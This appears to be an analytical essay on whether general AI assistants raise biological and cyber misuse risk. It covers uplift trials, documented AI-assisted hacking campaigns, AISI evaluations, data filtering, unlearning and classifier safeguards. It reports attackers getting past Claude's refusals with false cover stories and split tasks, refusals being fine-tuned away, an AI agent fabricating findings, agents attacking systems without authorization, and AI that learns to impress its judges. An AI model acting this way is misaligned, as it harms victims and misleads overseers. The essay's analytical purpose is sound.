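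Innocent explanations are also possible. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions partly because it was unsure of their aims. Research that makes a virus more dangerous can be legitimate and lead to vaccines. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. The company says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

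Outsiders cannot check these judgments without the names. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how its safeguards look. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that fall.

### The thresholds developers report

Developers set capability thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model reaches one, or when they can no longer rule out that it has. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under "AI Safety Level 3", a stricter set of protections in its safety policy. Amodei says the company's measurements suggested that models might be giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Anthropic applied the same protections to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5.

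Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial. The trial's interval for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling. The two results are not strictly comparable, since Anthropic's trials measured progress towards acquiring a bioweapon, while the laboratory trial measured success at lab work. Anthropic's trials were probably also much smaller. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for relying on groups as small as eight to ten people.

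Those protections were mainly for stopping novices from recreating known weapons. Helping skilled scientists with dangerous research is a higher threshold. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below it, but that the evidence is no longer certain for today's models and it cannot give the same assurance. It therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. As for novices, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree in another field through the whole process of producing a bioweapon.

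None of these statements establishes that a model has made an attack possible. A developer may lose confidence because its models have become more dangerous or because its tests have become too easy to rule out danger. But the statements do mark a change in what keeps the public safe. Older models lacked the knowledge to be of much use to an attacker, so they had a crude form of narrow capability whether or not anyone intended it. For its newest models, Anthropic relies on classifiers and access limits instead.

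### What still limits an attacker

Skeptics answer that knowledge was never the main obstacle. According to an article summarized by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, AI can lower some barriers, but the biggest practical bottlenecks are real-world testing and delivery. Even states with large budgets have struggled to turn biological weapons into something militarily useful. That history is less reassuring about terrorists, who don't need a weapon an army could use, but they would still have to get materials, find somewhere to work and be able to tell whether the product was any good.

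The laboratory trial left out most of these obstacles. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. They warn against concluding that a novice could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project alone. If AI makes one step 1.42 times as likely to succeed and leaves the others unchanged, the chance of completing the whole process, which starts very low, rises by at most the same factor.

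Some of the obstacles to biological misuse are weaker than they look. When researchers at MIT ordered DNA containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 suppliers filled the order, according to Amodei. He supports mandatory screening as a supplement to AI safeguards, not a replacement. Future AI systems might also take over more of the work. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a bioweapons project, obtained materials or made a pathogen by itself, but treats the possibility as a serious future risk.

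Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who want to kill at random may not want to use a disease, even if they had the skill. It could infect them too and is hard to aim at particular victims. They may also lack the patience for months of careful work, even with an AI to guide them. The laboratory trial gives this some support. Its participants received hourly pay and the promise of a bonus, yet 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and all but nine failed to complete the central tasks. Amodei replies that motives can change and that some terrorists are very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were.

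## Narrow capability and cyber misuse: what attacks and tests show

Hackers avoid most of the obstacles that slow bioterrorists. They need no laboratory or materials, can attack victims on another continent, and can usually retry a failed attack the same day. An assistant that can run commands on a computer can also carry out much of the attack itself, whereas in biology it can only advise the person doing the lab work.

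Computer attacks are also easier to study. They leave traces on the victim's network and, if the attacker uses a commercial assistant, in the developer's records. People have already carried out many attacks with assistants that anyone can buy, so researchers can count real victims as well as look at test scores.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which the company calls GTG-1002, was backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

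The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few decision points, such as before Claude used a weakness to break in or took data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next move. Copying and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

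Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers told it that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The high volume of activity eventually exposed them, and Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. Its safeguards ended the campaign, but only after some break-ins had succeeded.

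Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which must have offset some of the time it saved. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, and the code it wrote mostly connected those tools to Claude. So Claude mainly contributed labor rather than new hacking tools.

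### What outside experts disputed

Many security researchers did not believe the account or thought it exaggerated. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one of them, Daniel Card, calling it "a marketing stunt". Another, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces other organizations could use to check whether the same attackers had been in their systems. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, he also thought existing tools could already do everything the attackers had done. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement, and the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* notes that Anthropic had not explained how it linked the hackers to the Chinese government.

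Some critics suspected a commercial motive. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun meant that AI companies were using the story to get rules that favored them.

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things that nobody else can. Anthropic's explanation is that the attackers lied about their employer and divided up the task, neither of which takes special talent. But outsiders could not check whether it happened that way.

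Some security researchers doubted the technology itself. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, they had found that AI agents could not yet perform tasks with many steps without human input, and that agents automated attacks little better than decades-old tools did. The first claim now looks outdated, because the following spring a model completed a 32-step simulated attack by itself in a British government test.

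The complaint about missing evidence is also weaker for Anthropic's later cases. Its September 2026 report, which also disclosed the five biology cases, includes indicators of compromise for several groups of hackers. Microsoft had separately described one Russian group's method in July. The 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002, however, is still Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic says it based the figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it has not published the calculation.

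### Criminals and activists in 2026

The best-documented criminal cases of 2026 involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

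A Russian-speaking extortionist stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data. The attacker then targeted roughly 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model, but did not succeed.

The case that best fits Amodei's argument about will and skill is a French-speaking activist's campaign against European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organizations on his list. He copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine where people connected with a political movement could be looked up by name. Anthropic believes he acted alone. He ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so he did not pay for the AI.

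From such cases, the company concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. That is plausible, but there is no comparison group to show what these people could have done without Claude. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Two members of a Chinese espionage group that targeted about 50 organizations were undergraduates, but they were not clearly novices, since they were studying computer engineering and one had interned at a security company. In biology, a randomized trial does provide a comparison group, but there are no known attacks.

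Anthropic also picked the cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. The hackers all used known kinds of attack, relying on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

None of these hackers used the company's strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or the attackers may not have needed stronger models. Either way, the harm seen so far came from weaker models than those now scoring highest in tests.

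### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, measures AI models' hacking ability with simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first time a model completed all 32 steps.

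| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |

The last two results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank the best models with confidence. Three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%.

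The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Both simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-run company because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gotten it inside. Many real networks are weakly defended, as the ShinyHunters cases suggest.

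### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also has a collection of shorter exercises, each with an estimate of how long an expert would take. It uses a model's results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI does not yet know whether this reflects a faster trend or a one-time jump.

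The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates for software tasks using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. But the exercises have become too easy for the newest models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI's figures also understate what the models can do, because it limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep results comparable over time.

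### What "Critical" means

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
2. Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end.

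OpenAI first treated a model as having reached High, the level below Critical, in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. It placed Astra at Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1, two days before the model's release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. The targets were a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then realized that this version lacked some of the usual defenses. After another 12 hours, Astra had a working attack on the official release. It turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

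Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspects the score is too high because some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

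The outside evidence is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's first condition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI describes only two, both unnamed, in its expert tests. The case for putting Astra at Critical is therefore less settled than the label suggests, because it depends partly on a judgment that the model could do the same elsewhere. That judgment may well be right, since a model can often do more with extra time or better tools.

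The capability level also matters to people who worry about misalignment. OpenAI requires safeguards against both malicious users and models that attack systems without authorization, as some of the company's agents did in July 2026. An assistant that could not hack would be less dangerous in both cases.

### Tests without the public product's safeguards

Many of these tests measured what a model can do for someone who faces fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer, so in the terms used earlier, they are evidence about gross cost. OpenAI says AISI ran network simulations on OpenAI's models with the cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 do not specify the settings, but AISI warns that the results may not reflect what the public can use. Astra's published scores for exploiting flaws come from a special access program for defenders rather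 than the default product.

The model's refusal rate is the best figure for estimating the net loss of safety. On requests designed to get around the models' training, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight tries. In practice the attempts would not be independent, the classifiers might catch a request the model accepted, and OpenAI might notice the attacker and ban him. But he could also open another account or steal one, as several of the hackers in Anthropic's cases did.

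### From ability to harm

Broad assistants help defenders as well as attackers, and the safety calculation should include the harm that defenders prevent. Suppose AI doubled attempted break-ins from 1,000 to 2,000 a year but improved defenses enough to halve the success rate from 10% to 5%. There would still be 100 successful break-ins a year, so dropping the restriction would cause no gross loss of safety. If defenders gained more than attackers, dropping it would increase safety.

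There is some evidence that AI helps defenders. Astra wrote reports and patches for the flaws it found, and OpenAI passed them on to the software's makers. According to AISI, defenders report significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. But a patch only protects people who install it, and the attackers of 2026 mostly got in through weaknesses that their victims could already have fixed. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they no longer detected it. Anthropic thinks that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around new defenses faster than anyone can develop them. Large software companies will probably gain the most from AI defense, while organizations that already struggle to install updates could end up worse off.

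Skeptics are right that attackers had other tools. Network scanners and password crackers existed long before AI assistants, so harm that hackers could have done with those alone is not part of the cost of dropping narrow capability. But AI models with downloadable weights do not reduce the gross cost, because their developers dropped the restriction too. Morris, in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, reports Google's finding that hackers linked to China install such models on networks they have broken into, where no AI company can monitor them. These models make safeguards on commercial assistants less effective, which moves the net cost closer to the gross cost.

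Losses may also grow more slowly than test scores. People still have to choose the victims and turn stolen data into money, and AI makes an attack cheaper without making it much more profitable. Attackers will probably hit more small targets that weren't worth the trouble before, so the number of victims would rise faster than total losses. AI also mainly helps certain attackers. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argues that speed and scale help attackers who want to hack everything and don't mind being noticed, while Western governments will probably keep to slower, quieter methods.

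No one has measured how much broad assistants have added to losses so far. The September 2026 cases include figures for data stolen and organizations affected, but few sums of money, and a ransom demand doesn't show how much was paid. But even a small effect could matter. If worldwide cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, the estimate that Anterola and colleagues cite, a 2% increase would be $10 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is slightly more than the loss from 950 deaths a year, the minimum expected in the influenza scenario before safeguards. The comparison is crude, but cyberattacks could account for a substantial part of the safety lost by dropping narrow capability, even if they kill no one.

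## Whether narrow systems prevent misuse, and whether narrowness can be restored

The trials and attacks described so far involved general assistants, so they cannot show how much misuse would have happened with narrow AI. Narrowness may have prevented less misuse than the misuse ranking assumes, because some narrow systems are themselves dangerous, and because the plan for task AGI relied on trustworthy operators to prevent misuse, regardless of how much the system knew.

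### Narrow models that design viruses

A genome language model learns from DNA sequences much as ChatGPT learns from text. It cannot write an email or fix a program, so it is about as narrow as modern AI gets. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes, which they say nobody had done before with generative AI.

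The team started from ΦX174, an 11-gene bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) that infects E. coli. They trained the models further on about 15,000 genomes from the same family of viruses, generated thousands of designs and screened them by computer. They made nearly 300 of these in the laboratory, and 16 were working viruses. One had a genome only about 93% similar to any known genome, different enough to count as a new species under some guidelines. Some of the new viruses killed E. coli faster than ΦX174 did, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. A mixture of them also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a mixture of its natural relatives failed.

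None of these viruses infects people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory, but adds that the barriers between design and production are falling. Hindustan Times notes that general AI improves with massive computing power, whereas a relatively light model can design viruses once trained on detailed biological data.

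A world with only narrow AI would probably still have had genome models, because they are useful in medicine and don't need general intelligence. So narrowness would not have prevented all biological misuse. But this doesn't reduce the safety lost by dropping narrowness, because the harm people could do with a genome model alone would occur with or without general assistants.

### Experts and novices

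Narrow design tools also take a lot of skill to use. King and colleagues tried six widely used gene-finding programs, and none could find all 11 genes in ΦX174, so the team built its own. The models could not reproduce ΦX174 before the extra training. The team then had to develop a laboratory method for making and testing hundreds of genomes. A novice given the same models would have made no progress. But a general assistant will explain a procedure in plain language to anyone who asks, and the uplift trials suggest that this helps novices at least somewhat.

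This reply addresses concerns about how many people could attack better than concerns about how bad an attack could be. RAND (2026) distinguishes three dangers, which are that AI could help people acquire biological weapons, get around controls on materials, or design weapons that do not exist in nature. Design tools contribute mainly to the last. Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's report on the subject, notes that the worst pandemics in history came from diseases that were new to people's immune systems. An expert with a design tool might be able to create such a disease deliberately. Keeping AI narrow could therefore have reduced the number of attackers without reducing the severity of the worst attack.

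The two kinds of system are also starting to work together. Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026, OpenAI and its research partners used about 2,000 AI agents to analyze data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. If agents learn to run genome models equally well, a novice might no longer need the expertise that King's team had. Any resulting harm would count against dropping the narrow-capability restriction, because a genome model can't teach a beginner how to use it.

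### The operator as a safeguard

Arbital concedes that task AGI gives its users a lasting temptation to misuse it, and the design does little to stop those who give in. In a discussion with Christiano on the same page, Yudkowsky explains that a genie carries out short-term goals its programmers choose, and that the humans must work out whether those goals lead to good long-term results. A genie would therefore not evaluate whether an order was a good idea. A genie built to limit side effects would report any large effects it expected and let the user check them, but a malicious user would approve them.

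So protection against misuse had to come mainly from choosing the right operators, though Yudkowsky does not say this explicitly. Restricting who operates a system is separate from narrowing what it can do, since a narrow genome model can be available for anyone to download and a general model can be limited to a few trusted people.

Commercial assistants dropped both narrow capability and vetted access, which makes it hard to say how much misuse each restriction would have prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general assistants open to the public lead to 100 attacks a year. Making them narrow would reduce that to 20, and limiting them to vetted users would reduce it to 10. Narrowness would then prevent 80 attacks and vetting 90, so at least 70 of the 100 attacks would be prevented by either restriction alone. It would be correct to say that narrowness would have prevented 80 attacks,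 but vetting would have prevented most of the same ones.

Vetting has an obvious weakness, since a trusted person can turn out to be dangerous. The biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins would probably have passed.

### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Developers have three main ways to restore some narrowness to a general model. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, remove knowledge after training, or control what users can get out of the model.

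In the best-known test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material relevant to biological weapons removed. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a leading assistant has.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". This caught 8.42% of the documents used in the main part of training. In the second, a small language model read the flagged documents and decided which were hazardous. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter, which removed everything the word list flagged, with a weaker one that used the second stage for the final part of training.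 In that part, the small model cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

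The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of hazardous-topic text, over ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. That is still a small obstacle in absolute terms, because one such attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to get good training text than to pay for the computing. They cite the collection of texts and test questions they drew on, which cost over $200,000 to create.

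An attacker might not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still use the information in the text. This matters more now that assistants routinely search the web. The researchers reply that someone who can find the text with a search tool could also read it without AI. That is true for a single fact, but less convincing for a project in which the assistant has to find, combine and explain dozens of papers.

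Anthropic's filtering had a more modest effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so we can infer little about models that know as much as a virologist. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

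The filter that was best at recognizing dangerous passages written by an AI did not help with real training data. When the team used it as a second check, the model's score on dangerous knowledge rose slightly.

### What the 2026 follow-ups add

A model can learn about a subject from brief passages in documents about something else. GPT-2 learned some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents with only occasional French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, to remove a dangerous sentence and keep the rest of the page. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

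Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent reduction in computing power was only about 30-fold. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology, the nearest subject, and none that the researchers could detect in other sciences or the humanities. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, probably because refusing only requires detecting that a subject is unfamiliar.

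The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their training compute. *DETER* (2026) reports that stronger fine-tuning can greatly reduce the durability found in earlier experiments, so a safeguard may seem durable mainly because its testers used weak attacks.

Medicine is also a broad subject with its own vocabulary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrower behaviors. Weapons knowledge is harder to separate from useful science. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the facts that help people make vaccines also help them create biological threats, and dangerous and harmless texts share the same concepts. The paper's method leaves dangerous sentences in the training data but puts a marker before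 each one. This keeps the knowledge available to scientists but does not make the model narrow.

Some developers already filter their training data. OpenAI said it removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data of a model with public weights (Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had explained exactly what it removed or how well this worked, so outsiders cannot tell how much filtering has restored narrowness in the models people use.

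The Evo models' developers also filtered the training data, leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans. King and colleagues report that this kept Evo 2 from designing such viruses. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dangerous abilities. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so we do not know how much of the filter's protection remained.

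### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run. Developers would prefer to train on everything and then use what researchers call unlearning to delete whatever turns out to be dangerous.

One leading method, RMU, trains a finished model so that dangerous text produces random internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. Another, circuit breaking, similarly scrambles how the model processes dangerous material. Both can make a model look very ignorant. Rathi and Radford found that a model treated with RMU was at first much worse at predicting medical text than their filtered models. But it improved almost as soon as they began fine-tuning it, and it needed only one-thirteenth as much text as their best filtered model to catch up with an untreated model.

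Unlearning apparently hides knowledge more than it erases it. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A company that fine-tuned such a model for its own business could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

Unlearning can still complement filtering. Circuit breaking kept models from using dangerous text supplied to them, even when it contained the answer, which filtering could not do. Every defense the researchers tried failed when they both fine-tuned the models and supplied the text. Teaching the filtered models false facts about biological threats often raised their scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false information made the models more familiar with the subject.

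*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) combines the two approaches. During training, its method steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a designated set of parameters, which developers can then disable. In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects than filtering caused. It also handled labeling mistakes better, because knowledge from unlabeled dangerous text still tended to end up in the designated parameters. If this works in large models, a developer could perhaps train one model and release it with or without the dangerous knowledge, but the model in the published test was far more limited than a frontier assistant.

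### Classifiers and tiered access

The safeguards that developers now rely on most leave the knowledge in the model and control who can use it. Besides classifiers, they include tiered access, which lets approved users do things that the default product refuses. For example, the default version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses most requests for help with hacking, while a special program gives approved defenders access to more of the model's hacking ability. This restores a weak form of the operator restriction, since OpenAI decides who may use the dangerous capabilities.

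A classifier strict enough to be safe also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Claude Fable 5's classifiers blocked many ordinary biology questions when the model came out, according to Hindustan Times. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced these false blocks by about 85%, and in September it began giving vetted life scientists wider access.

An example with invented numbers shows why false blocks are such a problem. Suppose that one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of dangerous questions but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would block about 100 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Cutting false blocks by 85% would still leave about 15. A truly narrow assistant would be worse for scientists, because it could not answer any of these questions.

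People have already gotten around such controls with false stories, stolen accounts and more permissive services. OpenAI pays vetted testers up to $50,000 to find weaknesses in its biological safeguards before attackers do. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to make attacks much less successful but not to stop them all.

They also suggest combining tiered access with filtering. A developer could train a model without dangerous knowledge, then connect it to a restricted database when a trusted scientist is using it. Filtered models can use text they are given, which would be an advantage in this case. Someone who got past the classifiers would still have to find the dangerous facts elsewhere and supply them, because the model would not know them.

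### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards that are not part of the model don't help once someone downloads its weights. A classifier, for example, is a separate program that runs on the developer's servers, so the download doesn't include it. The user can then run the model on a private computer, where the developer cannot see requests or cut off access. Refusals are part of the model, but a user can remove them with a little fine-tuning. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies if it later discovers a problem.

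Filtering is therefore especially important for public weights, because every copy lacks what the model never learned. But it only makes misuse harder, since an attacker can retrain the model or supply the missing text.

Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate the lag at six to twelve months. That estimate relies on studies from 2024, so the gap may have changed. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in the spring of 2026. If the estimate still holds, open models should match it between the fall of 2026 and the spring of 2027. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the lag means open models can handle tasks about one-sixth to two-fifths as long as the best closed models can.

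So a safeguard on a hosted service may delay a dangerous ability by only about a year. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it to fix their software or prepare for an epidemic. But because the delay is short, the net loss of safety from dropping narrow capability may not stay small, even if it is small for this year's best model.

Safeguards outside AI, such as DNA screening, are more robust because they don't depend on which model an attacker uses. Several leading AI companies have asked the US government to make screening mandatory, but Hindustan Times reports that the government has not yet passed a law requiring it. RAND argues that an attacker could get around any single layer of protection, so it recommends nine.

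### Dangerous abilities that come from general ones

A deeper objection, from Yudkowsky, is that a general system's abilities come from shared machinery, so there may be no separate part to leave out. He mentions people who want to limit an AGI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion", as if every AI must have these components. He argues that one has to understand how the system works inside before one can know which limits are easy to impose.

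This is a particular problem for filtering and unlearning. A model that has never read about a certain weapon might work out the missing steps from ordinary chemistry and biology. The experiments so far cannot rule this out, because they used small models that were poor at reasoning. Evo 2 is some evidence against the objection, since training on millions of other genomes did not enable it to design the viruses its developers had left out of the training data. But Evo 2 is much less general than the systems Yudkowsky had in mind.

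The objection probably matters less for biology than for hacking. Much of what a virologist knows comes from experiments, and a model cannot deduce how a particular virus behaves without the results. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on this kind of knowledge because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. They doubt that filtering can remove general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

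The flaws that hackers exploit, on the other hand, are in the software itself. A model that understands code well can find one without having read about it, as Astra did when it discovered two unknown flaws in OpenAI's tests. Filtering out every text on network security would make this harder, but the model could still find flaws by examining a program. To remove the ability completely, OpenAI would probably have to make Astra worse at programming, and programming ability is one of the main things its customers want.

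Classifiers avoid part of the problem, because they can block a dangerous answer however the model produced it. But a classifier that checks each request separately is unlikely to detect an attack split into harmless-looking tasks, as in the 2025 espionage campaign.

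## Human modeling: the case against it, the replies and the evidence

An assistant that knows nothing about virology or network security could still do harm if it knows enough about people. It could flatter its users into bad decisions, hide a mistake from the person checking its work, or help a scammer write to victims. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie would have been bad at all three.

Perhaps the fullest argument for building AI without human models comes from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They wanted more research on safe AI that doesn't use such models, but stressed that their arguments were not decisive. They use "human model" to mean anything that represents what people prefer or approve of, or that imitates how people think. Their main example is a model that predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome. The reward model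 in RLHF is very close to this, although they were writing more than three years before ChatGPT.

### A transit system for a new city

Suppose an AGI has to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers think they have solved the safety problems but are not certain, so they first run it in isolation on made-up city data, and then on stranger data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and statistics. Should the developers trust the system with the real city?

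Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far we can trust a transit design that looks good depends on whether the system that produced it models people. If it does not, the design probably is good, because the system has information about transit but none about what impresses judges. If it does, the design may look good because the system has learned what judges approve of. Judges cannot easily tell which is the case, because they can test the design only with their own judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures how well a student knows the material if he has studied it, but mostly measures how good he is at passing if he has practiced on past papers.

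A hypothetical example shows how much weaker the evidence can get. Suppose one design in ten is good, and judges approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. If the system learns what impresses the judges, so that they approve 60% of its bad designs instead of 10%, only one approved design in seven is good.

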